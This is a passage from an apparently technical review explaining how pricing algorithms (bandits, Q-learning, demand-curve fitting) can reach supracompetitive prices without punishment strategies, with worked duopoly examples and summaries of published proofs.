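# Supracompetitive prices from correlated learning, without reward-punishment strategies

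## The pricing game, the learning algorithms and the meaning of punishment

Algorithmic collusion usually means that competing firms let software set their prices and, without any agreement between the firms, the prices end up above the competitive level. Online sellers use such software largely because they have too many products to price by hand. Amazon.com sells close to 120 million different products, according to a count cited in *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021). The programs try out prices, record the profit from each and move towards whichever has earned the most. Similar programs bid in online auctions, where the counterpart of a high price is a low bid.

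Economists have traditionally explained lasting high prices by the threat of a price war, which keeps each firm from cutting its price. Learning programs can also reach high prices without any threat, because their trial prices, or their estimates of what each price is worth, can move together and lead each program to a wrong conclusion about its own price. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) distinguishes at least three phenomena that are all called algorithmic collusion: firms that estimate demand as if they were monopolists, programs that learn to reward and punish each other, and programs with no memory that still reach high prices. A small market is enough to show the differences between them.

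### Two firms and two benchmark prices

Two firms sell similar but not identical products and have no costs. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, the firm sells

d = α − βp + γr.

α is what the firm would sell if both prices were zero, β is how much its sales fall for each unit increase in its own price, and γ is how much they rise for each unit increase in the rival's price. Hansen and colleagues set α = 0.48, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, and the running example uses these values.

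The firm's profit is p(α − βp + γr). For a fixed rival price, profit peaks where α − 2βp + γr = 0, that is, at p = (α + γr)/(2β). At the Nash price both firms are at this peak at once, so neither gains by changing its own price alone. Setting r = p gives

Nash price = α/(2β − γ) = 0.48/1.2 = 0.4.

This is the competitive benchmark. It lies above cost because the products differ, which leaves each firm some market power of its own.

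Now let one owner set both prices. Each product then earns p(α − (β − γ)p), and the peak moves to

monopoly price = α/(2(β − γ)) = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

The gap between the competitive price of 0.4 and the price a joint owner would charge comes from customers who switch products. Of every 0.9 sales a firm loses by raising its price, 0.6 go to the other product, and a joint owner would still make those sales. Any price above 0.4 is supracompetitive, however it came about.

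*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) measures where a price falls between the benchmarks with a collusion index, which is the average price minus the Nash price, divided by the monopoly price minus the Nash price. The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) applies the same scaling to profits and calls the result the profit gain. A common price of 0.6 has a collusion index of 0.5 but a profit gain of 0.75, because profit flattens out near its peak. Each firm earns 0.18 at that price, compared with 0.144 at the Nash price and 0.192 at the monopoly price.

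Now suppose the firms can charge only 0.4 or 0.8. The demand formula determines every profit in the table, and each cell lists the firm's own profit first and the rival's second.

| | Rival charges 0.4 | Rival charges 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 0.4 | 0.144, 0.144 | 0.240, 0 |
| Firm charges 0.8 | 0, 0.240 | 0.192, 0.192 |

If its rival charges 0.8, a firm earns 0.24 by charging 0.4 and 0.192 by charging 0.8. If its rival charges 0.4, it earns 0.144 by charging 0.4 and nothing by charging 0.8. The low price is therefore better whatever the rival does, yet both firms earn less when both charge 0.4 than when both charge 0.8, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Customers are worse off when both firms charge 0.8, because they pay twice the price and each firm sells 0.24 units instead of 0.36.

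### How the programs learn

The firms do not know this table, so their programs have to estimate it. A bandit algorithm (the name comes from slot machines, with each price as one arm) records the average profit of every price it has tried and how many times it has tried it. It usually charges the price that looks best, but sometimes it explores, which means charging another price to collect data on it. In the simplest version, ε-greedy, the program picks a random price with a small probability ε and the best-looking price otherwise. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each average that is larger for rarely tried prices, then charges the price with the highest total, choosing at random only to break ties.

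For a single seller with stable demand, UCB is guaranteed to find the best price eventually. That guarantee no longer holds once a rival is also learning. Hansen and colleagues study programs that treat profit as a function of the firm's own price plus random noise, although it depends on both firms' prices. This model is misspecified, but firms have a practical reason to use it because it reduces the problem to one price and one profit curve.

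Whether omitting the rival's price does harm depends on how that price moves. Suppose the rival charges 0.8 in a share q of periods, regardless of what the firm does. The firm's low price then averages 0.144 + 0.096q and its high price 0.192q. The low price leads by at least 0.048 for every q, so a program that ignores its rival's price still reaches the right answer. Now suppose the two firms always try the same price in the same period. The firm's records then contain only the cases in which the prices match, with averages of 0.144 for the low price and 0.192 for the high one, so the high price leads by 0.048. Both averages are accurate, but comparing them attributes to the firm's own price an effect that belongs partly to the rival's. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and correlated experimentation produces it here.

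Q-learning, the other main family, keeps a running value estimate for each action, the Q-value, and nudges it after each payoff. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, write out the version without memory. After the program charges price a and earns a profit,

new Q(a) = old Q(a) + λ × [profit + δ × (highest current Q-value) − old Q(a)].

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far one payoff moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, at least 0 and below 1, is the weight on the next period's profit. Papers in this field often write α for the learning rate, but λ avoids a clash with the demand formula. For example, with λ = 0.1, δ = 0 and an estimate of 0.144 for the low price of 0.4, a firm that charges 0.4 for one period while its rival charges 0.8 earns 0.24. Its estimate for the low price then rises to 0.144 + 0.1 × (0.24 − 0.144)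 = 0.1536.

The estimate for 0.8 does not change in that period, even if it is out of date, because under asynchronous updating the program revises only the estimate for the price it chose. Under synchronous updating, it would revise every estimate, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

A Q-learner with memory keeps a separate set of estimates for each state, meaning each recent history it can distinguish. If it stores both firms' prices from the last period, the two-price game has four states and so eight Q-values. Calvano and colleagues allow 15 prices per firm, which makes 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. As with UCB, there is a proof that Q-learning succeeds for a lone learner under suitable conditions, but the proof does not apply when a rival's behaviour keeps shifting.

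### What counts as punishment

A learner with states can make its price depend on what its rival did last. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, uses this kind of dependence to define collusion. Under his definition, firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from that price. High prices alone are not enough. He gives the example of a price floor that firms lobbied a government to impose, which raises prices above the competitive level without collusion.

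The textbook example of a reward-punishment strategy is the grim trigger. A firm charges 0.8 as long as both firms charged 0.8 last period, and otherwise charges 0.4. If two firms follow this rule and start at 0.8, they stay there and each earns 0.192 per period. A firm that cuts to 0.4 earns 0.24 in that period and 0.144 in every later one. With δ = 0.95, staying at 0.8 is worth 0.192/0.05 = 3.84, and cutting is worth 0.24 + 0.95 × 0.144/0.05 = 2.976. In this market the threat is enough to deter a cut whenever δ is at least 0.5. It is also credible, because 0.4 is the best reply to a rival that charges 0.4 permanently.

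Milder punishments can fail to deter price cuts. If the firms return to 0.8 after a single period at 0.4, a cut gains 0.048 today and loses 0.048 tomorrow. Since tomorrow counts for less, cutting pays at any discount factor below 1. Two periods of punishment are enough once δ exceeds about 0.62. So a price that drops after a rival's cut and later recovers doesn't prove deterrence unless the discounted loss outweighs the gain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore call a rule a punishment scheme only if it responds to departures from a prescribed path and the response makes departing unprofitable.

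Algorithms that remember past prices do not necessarily punish undercutting either. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners end up with a grim trigger, and separate conditions under which they charge the high price whatever happened before, which it calls "naive collusion". A firm could undercut such a rival forever without provoking retaliation.

Papers differ on whether "collusion" requires threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes that many economists think it does, whereas *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive outcome. The collusion index fits the second usage because it measures only the price level, not its cause.

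### Three designs that leave no room for it

To test whether high prices can arise without threats, researchers can build learners for which threats are impossible. There are three ways to do this.

One way to rule out punishment is to withhold the rival's price from the program. The bandits of Hansen and colleagues receive only their own profit (or, equivalently, ignore the rival's price), so they cannot follow a rule such as "charge 0.4 if the rival charged 0.4". A rival's price cut lowers the profit the program records and may in time change which price looks best, but the program cannot distinguish the cut from bad luck.

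Another way to rule out reward-punishment strategies is to remove memory. The Q-learner in the update rule above has a single state, so its estimates cannot distinguish the period after a price cut from any other period. This is true even with a high discount factor, because the term δ × (highest current Q-value) enters the update in the same way whichever price the firm has just charged. The program therefore cannot record that cutting its price today means lower profit tomorrow. One firm's price cut can still be followed by the other's. Banchio and Mantegazza describe how one learner's switch to the low price soon makes the low price the better choice for the other, and joint low pricing then lowers both firms' estimates of it. This might look like a price war on a chart, but neither program has a rule for retaliating.

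The remaining way is to set δ to zero. A learner with memory and no concern for the future could still respond to a rival's price cut, but the prospect of such a response would not deter it from cutting its own price. It would count the extra 0.048 it earns today from undercutting and give no weight to later losses.

Ruling out punishment does not determine the price. Calvano and colleagues, whose main claim is that Q-learners with memory do learn to punish, ran these restricted cases as a check. As they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarseness of their price grid could explain about 12 points of what remained. The gain rose slightly at still lower discount factors, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Without memory the gain was also modest. They concluded that their learners price more or less competitively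 when nothing else is rational. They also discuss a 2008 experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak that found the opposite pattern, in which Q-learners choosing quantities restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs failed to learn. They may be right, but a failure to learn that raises prices is the phenomenon at issue here. Whether it appears seems to depend on details such as how much the programs explore and which estimates they revise.

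### Why the cause matters

Customers pay 0.8 either way, but the remedies differ. A firm on a grim trigger stays at 0.8 because of how its rival would respond if it deviated, so an authority can target the pricing rule that creates this threat. Harrington proposes to prohibit outright certain pricing algorithms that support high prices, and to establish liability by reading the code or feeding the program test data. He argues that this is feasible for software but never was for managers, whose strategies stay in their heads. In his two-price example, the prohibited algorithms are those that make a firm's price depend on its rival's past prices, but he does not recommend this test for real markets. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) likewise aims to detect and dismantle the punishment structure in Q-learners.

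A bandit that never receives the rival's price would pass Harrington's illustrative test and could still charge 0.8. It contains no threat to remove. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put it, one can monitor an outcome but deter only an agent that carries a rule. The remaining option is to change how the programs learn. Banchio and Mantegazza show that their mechanism disappears when a learner revises all its estimates at the same speed, or when the market operator gives the programs enough feedback. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, raises a broader option, in which a regulator requires algorithms from families that provably reach the competitive equilibrium. That would cover both learned tit-for-tat and statistical mistakes.

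These high prices may not need a remedy. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to quickly drop an algorithm that grossly fails to optimise, in which case high prices that rest on a mistake would correct themselves. In the running example, a firm at 0.8 does make a mistake, since it earns 0.192 when it could earn 0.24. But its owner sees earnings of 0.192, more than the 0.144 that competition would have brought, and so has little reason to complain about the software. Hansen and colleagues go further and suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to stay "willfully misspecified". The prices would correct themselves only if at least one firm looked for the more profitable price, using a method that does not move in step with its rival's.

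## Proofs that identical bandit algorithms settle on the high price

Two unconnected copies of the same pricing program can keep choosing the same price. If both follow the same fixed rule and have identical profit records, they choose the same price and earn the same profit, so their records are still identical at the start of the next round. Hansen and colleagues used this observation to prove a theorem about the bandit algorithm UCB in a market with two firms, two prices and no noise in profits. The setting is narrow, but a reader can check every step by hand.

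### The theorem for UCB

In round t, UCB gives each price the index

index = average profit at this price so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of rounds in which the firm has charged that price. The program charges the price with the higher index. The bonus shrinks as data on a price accumulate, but it also grows slowly with t, so a neglected price always gets another trial eventually. A price that the firm has never charged has an infinite index. Each firm therefore tries both prices once in the first two rounds, in random order.

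Under the theorem, both firms charge the same price in every round from round three on, and the share of rounds in which they charge the low price falls to zero.

The running example illustrates the first part. If the firms tried the two prices in the same order in the first two rounds, both earned 0.192 at the high price of 0.8 and 0.144 at the low price of 0.4. If they tried them in opposite orders, each firm earned nothing when it charged 0.8 against 0.4, and 0.24 when it charged 0.4 against 0.8. The firms had these two results in opposite orders, but UCB uses only averages and counts, so the order makes no difference. In both cases the two programs enter round three with the same numbers, calculate the same indexes and pick the same price. They then earn the same profit, so their records still match in round four, and so on.

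The second part is easiest to see after a matched start. The firms have then never charged different prices, so the averages stay at exactly 0.192 and 0.144 and only the bonuses change. Writing n(low) and n(high) for the number of rounds at each price, a firm charges 0.4 only if

√(2 ln t / n(low)) − √(2 ln t / n(high)) ≥ 0.192 − 0.144 = 0.048.

This requires the first square root alone to exceed 0.048, so n(low) must be below 2 ln t / 0.048², or about 868 ln t. The number of low-price rounds therefore grows at most logarithmically in t. The total number of rounds grows linearly, so the low price's share goes to zero.

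The firms settle on the high price slowly. From round 3 to round 18 they alternate between the two prices, because the payoff difference of 0.048 is small compared with bonuses that start at about 1.5. For later rounds, setting the two indexes equal gives approximately how many times the firms have chosen each price.

| Rounds played | Rounds at the low price | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
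| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 5,700 | 5.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,700 | 0.97% |

If a round lasts 15 minutes, one of the intervals that Hansen and colleagues mention, 10,000 rounds take about three and a half months and a million take more than 28 years. How quickly the programs settle on the high price depends on the scale of the profits, though. UCB's bonus suits payoffs that range from 0 to 1, and the profits here never exceed 0.24. If both programs divided every profit by 0.24 before recording it, the low price would account for about 3% of the first 10,000 rounds instead of 20%.

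After a mismatched start, the low price averages 0.24 against 0 for the high price. Every later trial is matched, so those first two results carry less weight as trials accumulate. After n trials of each price, the low price averages 0.144 + 0.096/n and the high price 0.192 − 0.192/n. The high price therefore has the higher average once each price has had more than six trials, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

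After six trials of each price, both averages equal 0.16. UCB breaks ties at random, so the two firms may choose different prices in round 13, which the published proof does not address. If they do, each firm switches to the other price in round 14. Their records then match again, but the high price takes longer to move ahead. The claim that prices match in every round from the third on therefore requires that either no exact tie occurs after the opening or both programs break it in the same way.

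The absence of noise matters much more. With random shocks to profit, the two firms' records would differ after the first round, and their choices would no longer have to match. Hansen and colleagues argue informally that large shocks make the early trials nearly independent, so both firms learn the advantage of the low price. They leave open how much noise this takes and study the question by simulation.

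### Average profit at a price and the effect of changing it

After a million rounds, both firms charge 0.8 about 99% of the time. In any round where both charge 0.8, either firm would have earned 0.24 instead of 0.192 by charging 0.4 while the other stayed at 0.8. If the firms had a matched start, neither has a record of a round with those two prices.

A bandit algorithm learns the average profit from the rounds in which it charged a given price, but its owner needs to know how profit would change if the firm changed its price and the rival did not. When the rival's price moves with the firm's own, omitted-variable bias makes these averages a poor guide to whether undercutting would be profitable. Firms that fit a demand curve to their own prices alone can make a similar mistake, and *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that it can raise prices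 without any learned threat.

How closely do the prices have to move together? Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, answer this with a measure they call synchronicity. Let s(high) be the share of a firm's high-price rounds in which its rival also charged the high price, and s(low) the corresponding share for the low price. In the running example the firm's records show an average of 0.192 × s(high) for the high price and 0.24 − 0.096 × s(low) for the low price. The high price looks better when

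0.8 × s(high) + 0.4 × s(low) > 1.

If the two shares are equal, each must exceed five sixths. If the rival's price is independent of the firm's, the shares add up to 1 in the long run, so the left side cannot exceed 0.8 and the low price looks better. Douglas and colleagues prove that in every prisoner's dilemma they consider, whatever the profits, the low price looks better to at least one firm unless the two firms' price choices have a positive covariance.

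The illusion that the high price is better depends on rounds in which both firms charged the low price, so a simple count of matching rounds would not be an adequate measure. Suppose the firms matched in 12 of 14 rounds, and each undercut the other once in the remaining two. If the 12 matches were split evenly between the two prices, the high price earns about 0.165 on average and the low price about 0.158, so the high price looks better. If all 12 were at the high price, each firm's only record of the low price is the round in which it undercut its rival and earned 0.24, so the low price looks better by a wide margin.

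### Other deterministic algorithms

The proof of the first half of the theorem uses only the facts that the two programs are identical and that each program's record determines its next price, so it does not depend on the UCB formula. Douglas and colleagues therefore extend the result to any deterministic bandit algorithm that both firms use, provided that it tries each price at least once and bases its decisions on the counts and total profits rather than on the order in which the profits arrived.

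Both programs start with empty records, so they choose the same price in round one. Their records therefore stay identical, and they choose the same price in every later round. Once they have tried both prices, each has recorded 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one, and no later round can change either number. For example, two firms that test their prices in a fixed rotation for a month and then commit to the one that earned more would both commit to the high price, 0.8.

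This theorem is more general than that of Hansen and colleagues but guarantees less. Douglas and colleagues say that learners collude when, after some finite round, both permanently rank the high price first, regardless of how often they charge it. Two programs that alternated between the prices forever would meet this definition and still charge the low price of 0.4 half the time. The logarithmic bound on low-price rounds rules this out for UCB, but other algorithms need a separate argument.

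Douglas and colleagues also treat UCB separately, because its opening choice is usually random and the firms may therefore start with different prices. Their version has a bonus of k/√n, where k stays fixed over time. After a mismatched start, the high price has a recorded profit of zero, and the firms would never try it again if the bonus were too small. In the running example, k must exceed 0.144, the profit at the joint low price, to guarantee that they do. The original formula needs no such condition because its bonus keeps growing.

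All these proofs require the firms to run identical programs. If one firm has a larger exploration bonus than the other, their records may differ. Even so, Douglas and colleagues found that both firms ranked the high price first in 41% of simulated runs with unequal bonuses.

### What random exploration changes

Suppose that both firms use ε-greedy, with ε = 0.01, and rank 0.8 first. A random pick is equally likely to land on either price, so each firm charges 0.4 in 0.5% of rounds. When one does, its rival still charges 0.8 in 99.5% of cases, and in those cases the firm earns 0.24. Its average for the low price therefore moves towards 0.2395, while its average for the high price moves towards 0.1910. Eventually the low price has the higher average. After both firms have switched, the averages move towards about 0.1445 at the low price and 0.001 at the high price, so neither firm has any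 reason to switch back.

With random exploration, a firm sometimes cuts its price alone and sees what that earns, which never happens with the deterministic programs. Douglas and colleagues prove that ε-greedy learners rank the low price first in the long run for any constant ε above zero. They extend this result to all pairs of algorithms that keep a minimum probability on every price and whose probabilities eventually converge.

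A counterexample of theirs shows why the last condition matters. Two programs each charge the high price with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds. Each draws its own random numbers, but because both follow the same clock, their low prices fall mostly in the same rounds. This can make the high price look better. It does not in the running example, but it would if the joint high price earned 90% of the undercutting profit and the joint low price only 10%. Choosing prices at random therefore does not prevent this effect if something else, such as a shared timetable, correlates the programs' choices.

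Sellers may also reject constant exploration because it reduces profit. Even after finding its best price, a lone seller would keep charging worse prices in a fixed share of rounds. Algorithms that avoid this loss reduce their randomness toward zero over time, and competitive prices are then no longer guaranteed.

The outcome depends on how the randomness ends. Some programs pick prices at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to one for good. By chance, the two firms' random picks may match often enough for both to commit to the high price. Douglas and colleagues show that the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of random rounds. With the profits of the running example, their approximation implies that ten more random rounds cut the probability to about an eighth.

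In other programs the exploration rate shrinks gradually. Early random trials make the low price look better, so both firms begin to charge it most of the time, and its average falls towards the joint low-price profit. They now rarely charge the high price, so its average stays close to where the early trials left it. When exploration fades slowly, the rival also charged the high price in only about a quarter of those trials, which leaves the average at about a quarter of the joint high-price profit, or 0.048 in the running example. That is far below the joint low-price profit of 0.144, so the programs settle on the low price. If competition is more destructive, so that the joint low price earns less than a quarter of what the joint high price earns, the programs are likely to settle on the high price instead. This is an approximation, which Douglas and colleagues checked against simulations.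 An early spell of competitive prices is therefore part of what leads the programs to the high price, which is awkward for anyone who monitors such markets.

### Mean-based algorithms and the Nash price

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that mean-based algorithms end up at or next to the Nash price. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever a price's average profit trails another's by more than some threshold, it charges that price with a probability no larger than the threshold, which shrinks to zero over time. The average is what the price would have earned against the rival's actual prices over all past rounds, including those in which the firm charged something else. UCB instead averages only the rounds in which it charged that price. Douglas and colleagues use "mean-based" more loosely, for algorithms that decide from the average payoff of each option,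 which would include UCB.

With two prices, the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. In the running example, the low price beats the high price on this kind of average by at least 0.048, whatever mix of prices the rival has charged. Once the threshold falls below 0.048, the probability that a mean-based program charges the high price, 0.8, shrinks to zero. Whether the two firms' prices have matched makes no difference, because the comparison holds the rival's prices fixed.

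A program that sees only its own profit can estimate such averages if it chooses prices at random. Exp3, the main example of a mean-based algorithm, divides each profit by the probability with which it chose that price. If it charges 0.4 with a probability of one in ten, each profit at 0.4 counts ten times, to make up for the rounds in which it charged another price. The correction works because the program's random choice in a given round is independent of the rival's price in that round. After its opening rounds, UCB chooses at random only to break ties, so it cannot make this correction.

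By the theorem, mean-based learners in games with more than two prices converge to correlated rationalizable strategies. The set of these strategies contains every price that is a best reply to some belief in which rivals charge only prices from the set. "Correlated" means that a firm may believe its rivals' prices move together, which matters only when it has more than one rival. In a game with finitely many prices, the set is what remains after repeatedly removing prices that are never a best reply.

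In the running example, with prices between 0 and 1, the best reply to a rival price of r is (0.48 + 0.6r)/1.8. This is always between 0.267 and 0.6, so a price outside that range is never a best reply. If the rival also stays within that range, best replies lie between 0.356 and 0.467, and one step later between 0.385 and 0.422. Each step cuts the range to a third of its width, and the range converges to the Nash price of 0.4. If the firms can choose only from a grid of prices, at most the two neighbouring grid prices around the Nash price survive this process. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* shows that the surviving prices are also at or near Nash in two other standard models, one in which the cheapest firm gets all the customers and one with logit demand, where each product's market share changes smoothly with prices.

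The proof uses the same elimination steps, with past play in place of beliefs. Suppose all firms have long kept to the prices that survived the first few steps. A price that is not a best reply to any mixture of these then trails another price in average profit over all rounds by at least a fixed margin, so the firms almost never charge it. As new rounds accumulate, they outweigh the older history, and the next step can begin. The share of rounds in which all firms charge surviving prices tends to 1. The theorem allows noisy profits, as long as the noise is bounded and independent from round to round, and it allows firms to enter the market at different times. The proofs for identical deterministic programs would fail with a late entrant, because they need all firms to have equal records.

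The better-known no-regret property is not enough to guarantee this result. A no-regret algorithm earns on average, in the long run, at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. Two UCB programs that have settled on 0.8 fail this test, because each would have earned close to 0.24 per round by always charging 0.4 against the same rival prices. Hansen and colleagues point out that index algorithms such as UCB are not guaranteed to be no-regret when they face competitors, so the classical results on learning in games do not apply to them.

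In the two-price game, the no-regret condition would be enough to ensure competition, because a firm earns at least 0.048 less in every round at 0.8 than it would have earned at 0.4, so such rounds have to become rare. This argument fails when there are more prices to choose from. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) constructs a pattern of play in a logit market that satisfies the no-regret condition at arbitrarily high prices. But in the same paper's simulations of two standard no-regret algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, prices went to the Nash level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* classifies the families of both algorithms as mean-based, which would explain the difference.

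The convergence theorem applies only when every firm uses a mean-based algorithm, and it does not establish how long convergence takes. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, the known mean-based versions of Exp3 reduce their exploration too slowly to be practical. Most of the paper's experiments with Exp3 therefore use a faster version with a constant exploration rate, to which the theorem does not apply.

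## Proofs for firms that fit a demand curve without their rivals' prices

A bandit algorithm learns about each price separately, so it needs many trials. A simpler, common method assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. The program fits the line to the firm's own past prices and sales, charges the price that maximises profit along it, adds the result to its records and repeats. This is called estimate-then-optimise. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, by Baek, Farias and Wu, argues that firms are more likely to use it than Q-learning, which is harder to implement and slower to train.

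Firms often leave rivals' prices out of the fitted line because those prices are hard to collect. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) mentions software for petrol stations that can use nearby stations' prices, but only if the manager keeps checking them. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, add that an Amazon seller may also compete with other websites and local shops, which makes it difficult to monitor every rival's price.

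### The error in the fitted slope

Suppose a firm charges p, its rival charges r, and the firm sells

d = a − bp + cr + noise,

where a, b and c take the place of α, β and γ in the earlier demand formula. The firm fits its line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. With enough data, this gives

fitted slope = −b + c × Cov(r, p)/Var(p).

The last term is the omitted-variable bias. The ratio Cov(r, p)/Var(p) measures how much higher the rival's price tends to be when the firm's own price is one unit higher. If the two firms' prices have the same variance, this ratio is their correlation ρ, and the fitted slope is −(b − cρ).

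A least-squares line passes through the average price and average sales. If both firms' prices average u, average sales are a − (b − c)u, so the line's intercept is a + c(1 − ρ)u. Profit along a straight line peaks at the intercept divided by twice the steepness, so the firm next charges

next price = [a + c(1 − ρ)u] / [2(b − cρ)].

The price is steady when the next price equals u. Solving for u gives

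steady price = a / (2b − c(1 + ρ)).

The formula gives the Nash price, a/(2b − c), at ρ = 0 and the monopoly price, a/(2(b − c)), at ρ = 1. Baek and colleagues prove that it also gives the Nash price of a different game, in which each firm maximizes its own profit plus ρ times its rivals' profits. For a = b = 1 and c = 1/2, the values are:

| Correlation ρ | Fitted slope | Steady price | Most profitable reply to that price |
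|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

When ρ is positive, a firm underestimates how price-sensitive its customers are. At ρ = 0.5, a firm that charges 0.80 expects a cut to 0.70 to increase sales by 0.075 and lower profit from 0.48 to about 0.47. If its rival stayed at 0.80, the cut would increase sales by 0.1 and raise profit to 0.49. The firm's forecasts at 0.80 don't reveal the error, because the fitted line predicts sales of 0.6 and the firm sells 0.6 on average.

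Hansen and colleagues describe the same bias in seemingly opposite terms. In their abstract, they attribute the high prices to firms that overestimate their own price sensitivity. They clarify in their online appendix that they mean "higher (lower in absolute value)". They are comparing slopes with their signs, so −0.75 is higher than −1, and the firms are underestimating how strongly customers react to their prices.

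### Which prices can persist

The formula takes the correlation as given, but the firms' own programs chose the prices that produced that correlation. Hansen and colleagues therefore call this reasoning "almost correct" and ask which correlation the programs would produce.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, studied two such firms, building on work that Kirman began in 1975. Hansen and colleagues summarise the paper's three main results. If both firms know the true slope and estimate only the intercept, prices converge to the Nash price. If they know the intercept and estimate only the slope, prices converge to the monopoly price. If they estimate both, the outcome depends on the starting prices and can lie above or below the Nash price.

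The first two results follow from which parameter each firm has to estimate. If a firm knows the slope −b, its estimate of the intercept includes the effect of its rival's average price, which leads it to the best reply to that average. If it instead knows the intercept a, it fits a line from that intercept through its observed sales. When both firms charge the same price p, those sales are a − (b − c)p, so the line's slope is −(b − c) and the firm sets the price a joint owner of both firms would choose.

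For the third result, Cooper and colleagues constructed short price histories that keep both firms at a chosen price from then on. With a = b = 1, c = 1/2 and no noise, suppose that one firm charged 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the first three periods while the other charged 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Each firm's prices average 0.8, and the correlation between the two firms' prices is 0.5. The first firm sold 0.7, 0.55 and 0.55 units, which gives a fitted slope of −0.75, an intercept of 1.2 and a best price of 0.8. The second firm's estimates are the same. Both then charge 0.8 and sell the 0.6 units they predicted, so neither changes its price again.

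Firms with identical histories reach the monopoly price even faster. If both charged 0.6 and then 0.7, each sold 0.7 and then 0.65 units. The line through these two points has a slope of −0.5 and an intercept of 1, so both firms set their next price at 1.00. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* likewise finds that a single round of fitting leads to the monopoly price if the firms' past prices were perfectly correlated.

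Baek and colleagues show that, with two firms, a suitable correlation can keep the market at any price from a/(2b) up to the monopoly price or the highest allowed price, whichever is lower. In the example, the range is 0.5 to 1. Prices below Nash require a negative correlation. Baek and colleagues chose the histories to produce these prices, so the constructions show that such prices can last, but not which price firms are likely to reach.

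### Firms that keep experimenting

The later papers add experiments and study where prices end up. Lin and Sarıtaç (2025), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, derive a stability condition under which two firms of this kind converge to the Nash price. According to Baek and colleagues, Lin and Sarıtaç also find that prices can end up above the Nash price if the firms' exploration is correlated or if one firm's algorithm responds faster than the other's.

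Light and Wang study the first of these possibilities in more general markets, with any number of sellers and possibly nonlinear demand. Each seller works in batches. During a batch, it keeps a central price and tests small deviations from it. It then fits a line to the data from that batch alone, calculates the most profitable price and moves its central price part of the way there. Over time, the batches get longer and the deviations get smaller.

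Light and Wang prove that prices converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium. In this concept, which dates from the 1920s, each firm chooses its best price given a belief about how much its rivals' prices move when it changes its own. A common objection is that these beliefs need not match how rivals really respond. Light and Wang's sellers hold no such beliefs, and may not even know who all their rivals are. In their model, the "belief" only describes the bias in the sellers' regressions. For sellers that see no rival prices, it equals Cov(own test, rival's test)/Var(own test). With two identical firms and linear demand, this number replaces ρ in the steady-price formula.

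Shared repricing software could produce such a correlation. Suppose that two sellers each switch between a usual price and a test price, and that their shared software sends price updates in half of all periods. Each seller charges its test price with probability 0.9 in those periods and 0.1 in the others. One seller then charges its test price in 82% of the periods in which the other does, and in 18% of the rest. The difference, 0.64, is the implied belief, and with a = b = 1 and c = 1/2 the steady price is about 0.85. If both sellers tested in exactly the same periods, the implied belief would be 1 and they would reach the monopoly price. Light and Wang also mention large sales events and limits on how often sellers can update prices as possible causes of correlated tests.

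If the tests are independent, the bias vanishes and prices converge to Nash. The same happens with correlated tests if every seller includes every rival's price in its regression. Including only some rivals' prices can push prices below Nash. Suppose two small sellers each include a large seller's price but not each other's. Their tests have a correlation of 0.2 with each other and 0.6 with the large seller's. Controlling for the large seller's price, the correlation between the small sellers' tests is (0.2 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = −0.25. Each small seller therefore overestimates how strongly customers react to its own price, although all the original correlations are positive.

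Convergence requires sales to depend much more on a seller's own price than on its rivals' prices, and demand to be close enough to a straight line near the current prices. In the logit model, this usually holds if no seller's market share is too large. Light and Wang also take the correlation of the tests as given and assume that it settles down over time, so their theorem gives the price that results from a correlation but does not explain the correlation.

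In *Driven to Collusion*, Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) offer one such explanation, price imitation, in which firms' prices move together because the firms copy each other. Baek and colleagues report that here, too, firms reach the Nash price if they keep testing independently in every period and nothing else links them.

### Correlation after independent exploration

Baek and colleagues study firms that stop experimenting. Each firm first charges random prices around its own average, independently of the other firms, for example because managers set prices by hand before the software arrived. After that, it always charges the best price according to its fitted line, and it keeps all its old data. The firms' prices are uncorrelated during the random phase but become correlated as soon as the firms begin to optimise.

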